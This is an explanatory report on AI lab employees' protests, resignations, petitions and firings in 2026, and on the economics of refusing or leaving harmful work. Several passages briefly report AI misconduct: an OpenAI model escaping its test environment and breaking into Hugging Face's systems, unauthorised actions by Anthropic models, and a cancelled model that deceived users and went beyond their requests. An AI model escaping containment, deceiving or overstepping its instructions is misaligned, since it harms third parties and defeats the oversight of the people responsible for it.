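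The United States has no federal law written specifically to protect AI employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Securities rules forbid companies to obstruct reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI had done so through its agreements with employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and it has covered Anthropic's staff since the company went public in November 2026. A researcher who says that Anthropic misled investors about a dangerous model therefore has a clearer federal claim than one who says only that the model is dangerous. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to close that gap in May 2025.

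### The petition to pace automated research

The right to warn is useful only if someone acts on the warnings. By July 2026, many staff had concluded that no single company would act on them, so they appealed to the US government in Pacing the Frontier.

Pacing the Frontier says that society might need "the option to buy time". Its signers wanted the government to help develop tools for slowing automated research, but they did not specify which tools. One would presumably be a way to check that a rival is not secretly training a larger model.

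The statement had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories' seniority was more unusual than their number. They included Amodei and four of his Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief research officer, DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Google's head of AI safety. By contrast, Huxiu notes that outsiders led the 2023 call for a pause in AI development without the core staff of the leading companies, and that the call came to nothing.

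A safety failure the previous week had helped create the conditions for the petition. An OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Huxiu reported that Altman called it the first safety incident he had felt physically. OpenAI officially replied to the petition that the world might at some point have to control the speed of AI development, and that it hoped to help build the means to do so under American leadership. Google did not comment from its official account. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote beside his signature that he would like developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

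In August OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks, then resumed under tighter controls. Anthropic also took steps to pause training while it investigated unauthorised actions by its own models. The petition may not have caused OpenAI's pause, because the Hugging Face attack gave the company a reason to stop regardless. The attack also helps explain why so many signed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released.

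### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the AI industry after three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model is trained on vast amounts of data. He had worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he considered the more careful of the two, but he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly."

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Coxon's view that Anthropic's safety work is real but too weak to withstand competitive pressure. Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger and carried on because they expected anyone who overtook them to be worse. He believed no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

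Researchers had given similar warnings before when they left frontier developers, mostly OpenAI. This time, colleagues who were staying agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. He judged current models low-risk, but said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

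Hubinger's number was not startling in itself. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of advanced AI. But readers can dismiss an anonymous survey or a disillusioned former employee more easily than a manager describing his own department. Coxon's resignation ("exit" in Hirschman's terms) prompted people who kept their jobs to speak up ("voice").

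David Robinson left OpenAI less than a month later with a different complaint. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years there, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that the problem was the company's culture, which new rules or laws would not fix. OpenAI follows what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, then finds and fixes the problems. According to Сизов (2026), in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*, Robinson objected that this method guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more powerful. He wanted developers to work like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of backup and slow, laborious planning. OpenAI replied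 that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson's diagnosis may well be right, but it works poorly as a demand because no single act would show that OpenAI had acquired the culture of a nuclear plant. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had objected to a clause that OpenAI could delete in a week.

Skeptical online commenters quoted in 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they had held and sold. This information would be useful, since a person who is already rich gives up less by resigning. But it has no bearing on whether iterative deployment is dangerous, and a threat to their equity would silence the employees who have little money.

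### What followed Coxon's warning

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post. They also credit chief executives who were calling for a slowdown. Both write for the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on AI risk. On 12 September Amodei set out a plan for developing AI more cautiously. He had signed the July petition, so the resignation probably affected the timing of his statement more than his views.

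On 29 September executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, met President Trump and signed a voluntary safety pledge. He called it "morally binding", The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The next day the Washington Post reported that the Federal Trade Commission had opened a broad investigation of safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. In December Reuters reported that the six signatories had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, the first commitment in this sequence that an outsider could check.

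Coxon's resignation did not cause all of this. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), published the day after his post, already mentioned the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists. Its drafters must have started before he posted. Officials were also responding to a summer of unauthorised hacks by AI agents, which had given the public reason to worry. A resignation can give a worried public someone to name and quote.

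There is no sign that Anthropic has restored its promise to halt development if safeguards lag, which it removed in February. When Coxon left, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps as early as mid-October and at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale took place on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and raised more than $81 billion, the largest sum ever for such a sale. No evidence connects the later date or the lower price with the dissent. The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risks Anthropic was taking, which more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have since signed. Investors bought the shares even though it had been public for ten weeks that the company's alignment lead saw no clear path to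 a solution.

### Researchers and OpenAI's politics

In 2024 staff had little visible influence on what their employers told legislators. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier developers publicly supported SB 1047 that September, but OpenAI opposed the bill and Governor Newsom vetoed it.

By October 2026, Curi could point to two signs of researchers' influence at OpenAI: the company's support for the Illinois and California bills, and Greg Brockman's decision to drop his second donation to Leading the Future. Officials in Washington complained to Curi that the companies had become inconsistent, opposing some proposals and then supporting similar ones. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner.

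OpenAI says its positions change as its technology advances, which is plausible in the case of the bills. A company whose model has just broken into another firm's systems has its own reasons to want rules, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives now see some regulation as inevitable and want to shape it in their favour. These motives could explain OpenAI's last-minute support for the California bill about as well as pressure from researchers could. If the bill was going to pass anyway, OpenAI lost nothing by supporting it and gained some goodwill.

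Technical progress does less to explain why Brockman stopped donating to the political committee Leading the Future. It gave him no reason to stop, whereas withholding the money was a simple way to end the argument with researchers. Of the political changes at OpenAI in 2026, this is the one for which staff can most plausibly claim credit. It was also the smallest, since Leading the Future has other donors and Brockman had already given it the first $25 million.

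### The three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had "parted ways" with three employees who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI also said its investigation had uncovered a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

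All three had posted about AI risk in the preceding weeks. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%. Wang wrote that it was hard to overstate the danger of speeding towards AI that improves itself. Korbak lost his job within three weeks of writing, on 11 September, that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

The sequence suggests retaliation, but only weakly. Many other OpenAI employees had criticised the company or signed petitions and kept their jobs. Safety researchers who speak publicly about extinction are also among the people most likely to work with outside evaluators, so a genuine breach of the information-sharing rules would probably have involved outspoken people anyway. But a company that wanted to get rid of critics would look for such a breach. OpenAI has not published what the three shared. Joshua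 Achiam, its chief futurist until July, accepted that safety researchers cannot have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but argued that the kind of information matters greatly when judging such a damaging step. It would also help to know whether colleagues who had shared similar material kept their jobs.

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for leaking. He said that he had sent outside researchers a harmless planning document for comment, and that the real reason for his dismissal was a memo to the board about poor security. OpenAI denied that the memo had led to his dismissal.

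Both cases fall between the third and fourth principles of the 2024 letter. Since the exit agreements collapsed, OpenAI's staff have been able to state frightening opinions under their own names, but the law gives them little help in sharing the information behind those opinions. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. It does not mention independent evaluators, even though developers rely on them to test their models. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could weaken outside testing if staff now hesitate to tell evaluators anything without clearance.

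### Training runs and releases

Staff have had the most success with demands that one company could meet alone at little cost. OpenAI lost no revenue by deleting a clause from its exit contract, and Brockman saved money. Supporting a transparency bill costs more, but the bill also binds competitors. Stopping a training run does not bind competitors, and the company may lose the model on which next year's income depends. No frontier developer is known to have ended a training run because its staff protested. The closest case, OpenAI's two-week halt in August, followed a security incident.

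Releases have usually gone ahead over objections too. In May 2024 OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o, a new ChatGPT model, into about a week to meet a launch date, the Washington Post reported. Employees received invitations to the launch party before the tests finished. One of them told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process". OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its teams but it had not cut corners.

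In one documented case, staff concerns preceded the cancellation of a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in its programming tool, Codex. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, and on 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

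No petition or threat to resign is known to have played a part. The researchers were doing their jobs, and their finding influenced the decision because OpenAI had given them a role in making it. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the decision. A model that often ignores instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and the company had another model to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it launched the next day at a fifth of Astra's price. Public dissent may also have helped the testers, even if no one mentioned it, because the decision came three weeks after Coxon's post, when a release that went wrong would have been unusually embarrassing.

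The cancellation delayed the Astra line only briefly. By mid-November a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available, and Epoch AI, a research group, rated it about level with Anthropic's best model. The cancellation also did not reassure Robinson, who had led the drafting of OpenAI's current rules for judging dangerous models. His resignation essay appeared five days after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation.

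## Whether refusal stops work or moves it to others

When a company or a researcher refuses work, somebody else often does it instead. Another contractor made napalm after Dow, other companies took over Project Maven, and university laboratories kept designing missile guidance after they were separated from their universities. What a refusal achieves depends on how much of the work others take up, how soon, and how they do it, though people who defend such work often conclude that refusing it achieves nothing.

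Displacement, as used here, is the share of the work refused by an organisation that other people or organisations then do. Replaceability is the share of a person's contribution that their employer still gets after they leave. One can be high while the other is low. Google could easily have replaced the dozen people who resigned over Maven, yet it left the project. A company can also lose somebody irreplaceable and keep the contract, doing the work more slowly or less well.

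### When an organisation withdraws

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company withdraws from work worth $10 million a year. Its rivals need time to prepare, so nobody does the work in the first year. In the second and third years, the rivals do 80% of it.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work the company would have done | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Work rivals do instead | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
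| Work nobody does | 10 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

Over the three years, rivals take on $16 million of the $30 million of work, so displacement is 16/30, or about 53%. The other $14 million of work is never done, even though rivals soon take over most of the business.

The rivals may also do the work differently. Suppose the company's work would have caused one unit of harm per $1 million, and the rivals' work is 1.5 times as harmful because they accept looser terms. Their $16 million then causes 24 units of harm, so the refusal reduces the total only from 30 to 24. If their work is more than 1.875 times as harmful (30 divided by 16), the refusal increases total harm. In general, a refusal reduces harm only if displacement multiplied by the relative harmfulness of the replacement work is less than 1.

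The result also depends on the time period. Over ten years, the same rivals would do $72 million of the $100 million of work, and the refusal would backfire if they were only 1.39 times as harmful. Much of the benefit in this example comes from the first year, when no one does the work, and that year is a smaller share of a longer period.

Refused work is more likely to move to another company when many rivals can do it and the customer is determined to have it done. Open-weight models make refusal even less effective, because anyone can download their trained parameters, and a customer with a copy doesn't need any company's consent. Work is less likely to move when it requires rare skills, or when the companies with those skills agree to refuse it. Secrecy also makes a move less likely if only the refusing company knows how to do the work, although researchers who change jobs take much of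 what they know with them.

### Military contracts and capability research

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026 had most of the features that make work more likely to move to other suppliers. The Pentagon was determined, and OpenAI, xAI and Google were all willing to sell. The military kept using Claude while it arranged replacements, so it had no gap in the first year. OpenAI and Google also accepted looser terms than Anthropic wanted, so the replacement work was probably more harmful by Anthropic's own standards. Judged only by its effect on this work, the refusal looks useless or slightly harmful.

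However, the arithmetic leaves out the effect of a refusal on other developers' contract terms. OpenAI tightened its contract after a public backlash that would have been unlikely if Anthropic had quietly signed. A small improvement in a rival's contract can outweigh a lot of work moving to that rival, because the improvement applies to everything the rival does under the contract.

The calculation is different for capability research, which makes models more powerful. Once one developer shows that something is possible, others usually manage it too, so the date of the first success matters more than the amount of work. Suppose three developers would reach a dangerous capability in months 24, 27 and 30. If only the first stops, the capability arrives three months later, and if the first two stop, it arrives six months later. If only the third stops, the date doesn't change. This assumes that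 the remaining developers don't speed up by hiring staff from those that stopped.

Refusal doesn't permanently prevent the capability in this example, but a delay may be worthwhile because safety researchers and legislators can use the time. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that even holding progress at its present pace could be a win, because the companies are trying to go much faster.

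Delay may also have a downside. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that computing power keeps accumulating while developers hold back. When they resume, they could advance faster than before, leaving less time to study models that are nearly dangerous. This is a good reason to include computing power in any slowdown, but a weaker reason to reject a slowdown altogether, since safety researchers would still have had the extra months.

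### When one person leaves

When an employee quits, as in a student boycott, the developer loses only the difference between that person's contribution and the replacement's. If an engineer who contributes 10 units of work a year leaves the industry and the next-best candidate contributes 8, the developer loses 2 units a year. If the engineer instead joins a rival, and the candidate the rival would have hired fills the vacancy, the two companies together lose nothing.

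80,000 Hours rejects the idea that replaceability makes a harmful job acceptable. Its guide argues that a job offer is evidence that the person would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so they may not have a comparable candidate available. The guide also sees a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work oneself, even if somebody else would do it anyway.

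Some people leave because they don't want to work for a company whose conduct they object to, and that reason holds even if the company replaces them immediately. Sofia Liguori told Biddle that she could not bear to stay at Google because its technology would be used in killing.

Replaceability also weakens a common argument for staying. Benton says his former colleagues feel they must either continue and risk taking part in enormous harm, or stop and let "other, less conscientious people take their place". But if a safety researcher's replacement would be nearly as good, staying does little good. The argument works only for people whose replacements would be much worse, or whose posts the company would leave empty.

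### The case for leaving

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, published the best-known appeal to leave, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He addresses it to researchers he trained and others who learned from his work. He admits that he spent years minimising colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find the fixes in time, but he could no longer believe this after ChatGPT came out.

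Bengio does not condemn people who stay, and he concedes that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that their safety work has not slowed the race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He also rejects the two usual excuses for racing, which are that the United States must build self-improving AI before China does and that each company must get there first because only it would use the technology morally. He thinks no country or company is ready to build such systems safely.

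He compares the present with 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. The comparison is a better argument for an agreement between rivals than for resignations, since a few physicists leaving Los Alamos would not have changed either government's mind.

Bengio does give people who quit somewhere to go. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He is therefore recruiting as well as warning, which is a reason to read the essay critically. But LawZero also makes his proposal more practical, because safety researchers who move there can continue doing safety research.

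Alex Turner's case against staying at Google DeepMind is about bargaining. Demis Hassabis once tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent board, but Google refused. By Turner's account, Hassabis then concluded that a board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that it was better to have a trusted person at the table. Turner replies that this person faces the same crunch with worse incentives, including shares, friendships with colleagues and a self-image tied to the company. He cites Google's Pentagon contract, which contained no binding restriction, as evidence that this approach had achieved little.

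Turner also argues that the harm from staying grows over time. If people who publicly promised never to support autonomous weapons stay after their own line is crossed, everyone who negotiates with them learns that they will not act, and their next promise is less credible. Staying to keep influence may therefore reduce it.

Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, left in about September 2026. In an open letter on 1 December, he wrote that he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed" (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*). He objects to the belief that only Anthropic can be trusted to build AI safely, which keeps many of its staff there. He argues that a company that believes this about itself feels obliged to stay ahead of everyone else, which speeds up the race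 and makes cooperation harder.

### The case for staying

80,000 Hours recommends only certain jobs at frontier developers, mainly in alignment research, information security and safety policy. It advises people to avoid most others, including research that makes models more powerful, unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders. Bengio and 80,000 Hours would therefore give most pretraining researchers similar advice, but they disagree mainly about safety staff.

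The guide argues that safety researchers inside a developer can use stronger models, more computing power and information that outsiders lack, and can work directly with the people who will apply their results. It adds that they can set an example for the industry, citing Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which seems to have prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within a year. That case looks weaker now that Anthropic has dropped the policy's commitment to pause, although developers still publish such policies.

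Safety work can also help a company compete. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, is widely considered an alignment technique. It also made models much more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but says experts disagree about which research does.

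Like Bengio, the organisation has a potential conflict of interest. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The guide discloses this connection. The guide's last major update was in August 2024, so its advice predates the 2026 disputes.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why he joined Anthropic. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future, and he believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He joined anyway, to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thinks the only good reason to build superintelligence now is that somebody else otherwise would, and he supports a coordinated halt until people understand how to build it safely.

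For Carlsmith, whether Anthropic is good for the world doesn't settle whether he should work there. He thinks it probably is, and feels worse when he imagines the industry without it, but he also knows people who do good work inside organisations he considers harmful. Carlsmith takes several of the objections seriously:

- Working there might restrict what he says in public, so he agreed beforehand that he needs approval only for writing about his own work at the company.
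- A salary and shares might distort his judgement, so he plans to keep his finances in a state that would let him leave.
- Anthropic already employs too much of the field's safety talent, and he accepts that he is making this worse.
- His presence might suggest that he endorses the company, so he published his disagreements with it.

80,000 Hours similarly tells people to keep savings and friends outside the company and to be ready to quit. Both cases for staying depend on a willingness to leave, and Turner's experience suggests that this willingness is their weak point. Carlsmith writes that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race by itself, but he doesn't say what would show that the time had come. Colleagues could hold him to his promise more easily if he had named an event, such as the company training a model that failed a published safety test.

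### What happened after people left

No public data show who replaced the safety researchers who left frontier developers, so the evidence consists of a few well-known cases. The clearest is OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling superhuman AI. Several senior members left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly had not provided it. OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups.

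After Jan Leike left OpenAI, the company put John Schulman, one of its co-founders, in charge of alignment research. Schulman left within three months and joined Leike at Anthropic, and OpenAI did not rebuild Leike's team in its old form. This supports the people who say that safety staff are hard to replace. But their case for staying is weaker because the team did not get the resources it was promised even while its leaders were still there.

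The table shows where some prominent people went after leaving. They are not a representative sample, and not all of them left in protest. The information on Leung's and Kokotajlo's moves comes from *What should you do next?*, for which 80,000 Hours chose them as examples of influence.

| Who left | Where they went | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Seven OpenAI staff, 2021 | Anthropic | Founded a competitor |
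| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence | Founded another company that aims to build superintelligence |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | Anthropic | Continued alignment research |
| Jade Leung, OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | Became its chief technology officer |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | AI Futures Project | Founded it, and co-wrote a widely read forecast |
| Joe Benton, Anthropic | METR | Evaluates developers' systems from outside |
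| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind | No new job when he left | Published an account of his campaign |

The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI partly over differences about safety and started another frontier developer. Carlsmith and Zarkesh disagree about whether that was a success, but it shows that an exit over safety can increase the number of competing developers. Leike's move let him continue his research, but at a competitor. A company that hires a rival's safety researchers also gains prestige and can recruit others more easily.

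Not everyone who leaves an AI developer joins a competitor. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarises New York Magazine interviews with eight former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some turned to public campaigning or independent auditing, for example at AVERI, a new organisation. Others had no plan. One interviewee knew to stop taking part, resign and tell people, but had no idea what to do after that.

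Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 and left the industry four months later. His move to Anthropic probably did nothing to slow AI development, since a competitor got his work. When he left the industry, his resignation post drew 159 million views, according to Newton (2026) in *The AI safety vibe shift*. Anthropic could hire another pretraining researcher, but that would not undo the publicity. People who resign later can't count on a similar audience, because news organisations lose interest as resignations become common.

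Staying and speaking out has its own risks. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported that three safety researchers dismissed in October 2026 said OpenAI had fired them for their warnings, which the company denied. But people who stayed have also achieved results. Researchers inside OpenAI found the problems that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which an outsider could not easily have done because the model was not public. 80,000 Hours also credits current employees with winning clarifications and commitments about the company's political activities.

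### How departures change the workforce

When the most worried employees leave, a selection effect makes the remaining workforce less worried on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 30 of a developer's 100 researchers are very worried about its work, and 20 of those 30 resign. The company replaces them, but worried people tend not to apply, so only 2 of the 20 newcomers are very worried. The company now has 12 very worried researchers instead of 30, so far fewer people are likely to sign the next petition.

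Hiring and daily life at a company can have the same effect. 80,000 Hours warns that employees "are selected for their belief in the company's decisions", so a job applicant who asks them about safety will get a biased picture. It also warns that people's views drift towards those of their colleagues. Bengio's account of his own motivated reasoning shows that this can happen even to someone who knows the arguments well and doesn't work at a company.

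The evidence from 2026 suggests that departures do not leave only unworried employees behind. After years of departures, senior staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, Nolan reported. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers also signed the petition on the pace of research. OpenAI lost many of its best-known safety researchers in 2024, but its staff could still influence its politics two years later.

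Employees who leave may differ from those who stay more in their trust of management than in their fear of AI. 不懂经 notes that the leavers had known about the dangers all along, and some had joined because of them. They lost confidence in their companies' leaders, who listened carefully, promised changes and did not act. If so, the people who remain may be just as frightened, but more inclined to trust management or to think that nothing can stop the race. Coxon described the second attitude to TIME, in a passage that Bengio quotes, as an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people concentrate on making their own work as safe as they can. Surveys of how worried staff are would not detect this change, because it affects their willingness to act rather than their level of worry.

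When a researcher worried about safety moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the industry has as many worried researchers as before, but OpenAI has one fewer. Such moves give safety-minded staff more influence at the company that already listens to them most, and less at its competitors, whose decisions may matter as much.

### Refusing together

If every capable developer refuses the same work, almost none of it moves to others. But an agreement to refuse is hard to keep. Suppose two companies can each sign or refuse a $200 million contract. If both sign, they split it, and if only one signs, it gets everything. Each company earns more by signing, whether or not the other signs. Mutual refusal is stable only if signing alone would cost a company more than the $200 million it would gain.

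Employees could impose part of that penalty. Researchers at both companies could pledge to leave whichever one signed first, and not to join it from elsewhere. The second promise would prevent the company that broke the agreement from replacing the researchers it lost. But Turner, who considered a coalition of senior staff at Google, expected management to break it up by offering a few members retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million. The others would then doubt that leaving could succeed, and stay.

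Agreements also become more fragile as more developers join. If four developers each have an 80% chance of keeping their word, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 41%. Each developer needs to know whether the others are complying. News of a large military contract usually gets out, but a training run can stay secret, and Benton doubts that governments will find the political will for restraint while outsiders can't see what frontier developers are doing. He went to METR partly to show that independent checks are possible.

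Antitrust law is a further obstacle. Benton notes that companies that agreed to restrain themselves would currently risk liability. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a good motive may not excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. AI companies that refused a contract on ethical grounds would not be asking for more money, which might help their defense, but few general counsels would want to test that in court.

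However, a 1961 Supreme Court decision allows companies to lobby the government together, so it is much safer for them to ask for a slowdown than to arrange one. Congress could also pass an exemption for safety agreements. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, although private parties could still sue. Employees may have more freedom than their employers, since the Clayton Act of 1914 exempts much of what workers do together over their own labour from antitrust law. But a refusal by employees across companies to build a particular kind of AI would be a new case.

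Chief executives have begun to ask for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in September 2026. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also spoke at the UN Security Council shortly before Bengio published his essay, and he describes their speeches as very similar to his own. A company gives up little by asking for a slowdown while its competitors keep training. Bengio complains that the companies' leaders do not act as if they believe they have a choice. Their defenders can answer that anyone in such a race behaves this way until the others agree to stop.

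An agreement among American companies would also leave out Chinese developers. Bengio answers that China is no better prepared to build such systems safely. That gives China a reason to want an agreement too, but it doesn't guarantee that China would stop if American companies did. An American slowdown could still provide extra time equal to the American lead, as in the example of the three developers.

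The US government could remove much of the legal risk from a joint slowdown if it wanted one. It has little reason to do the same for companies that jointly refuse military contracts, because it is the customer. It has already punished Anthropic for refusing on its own.
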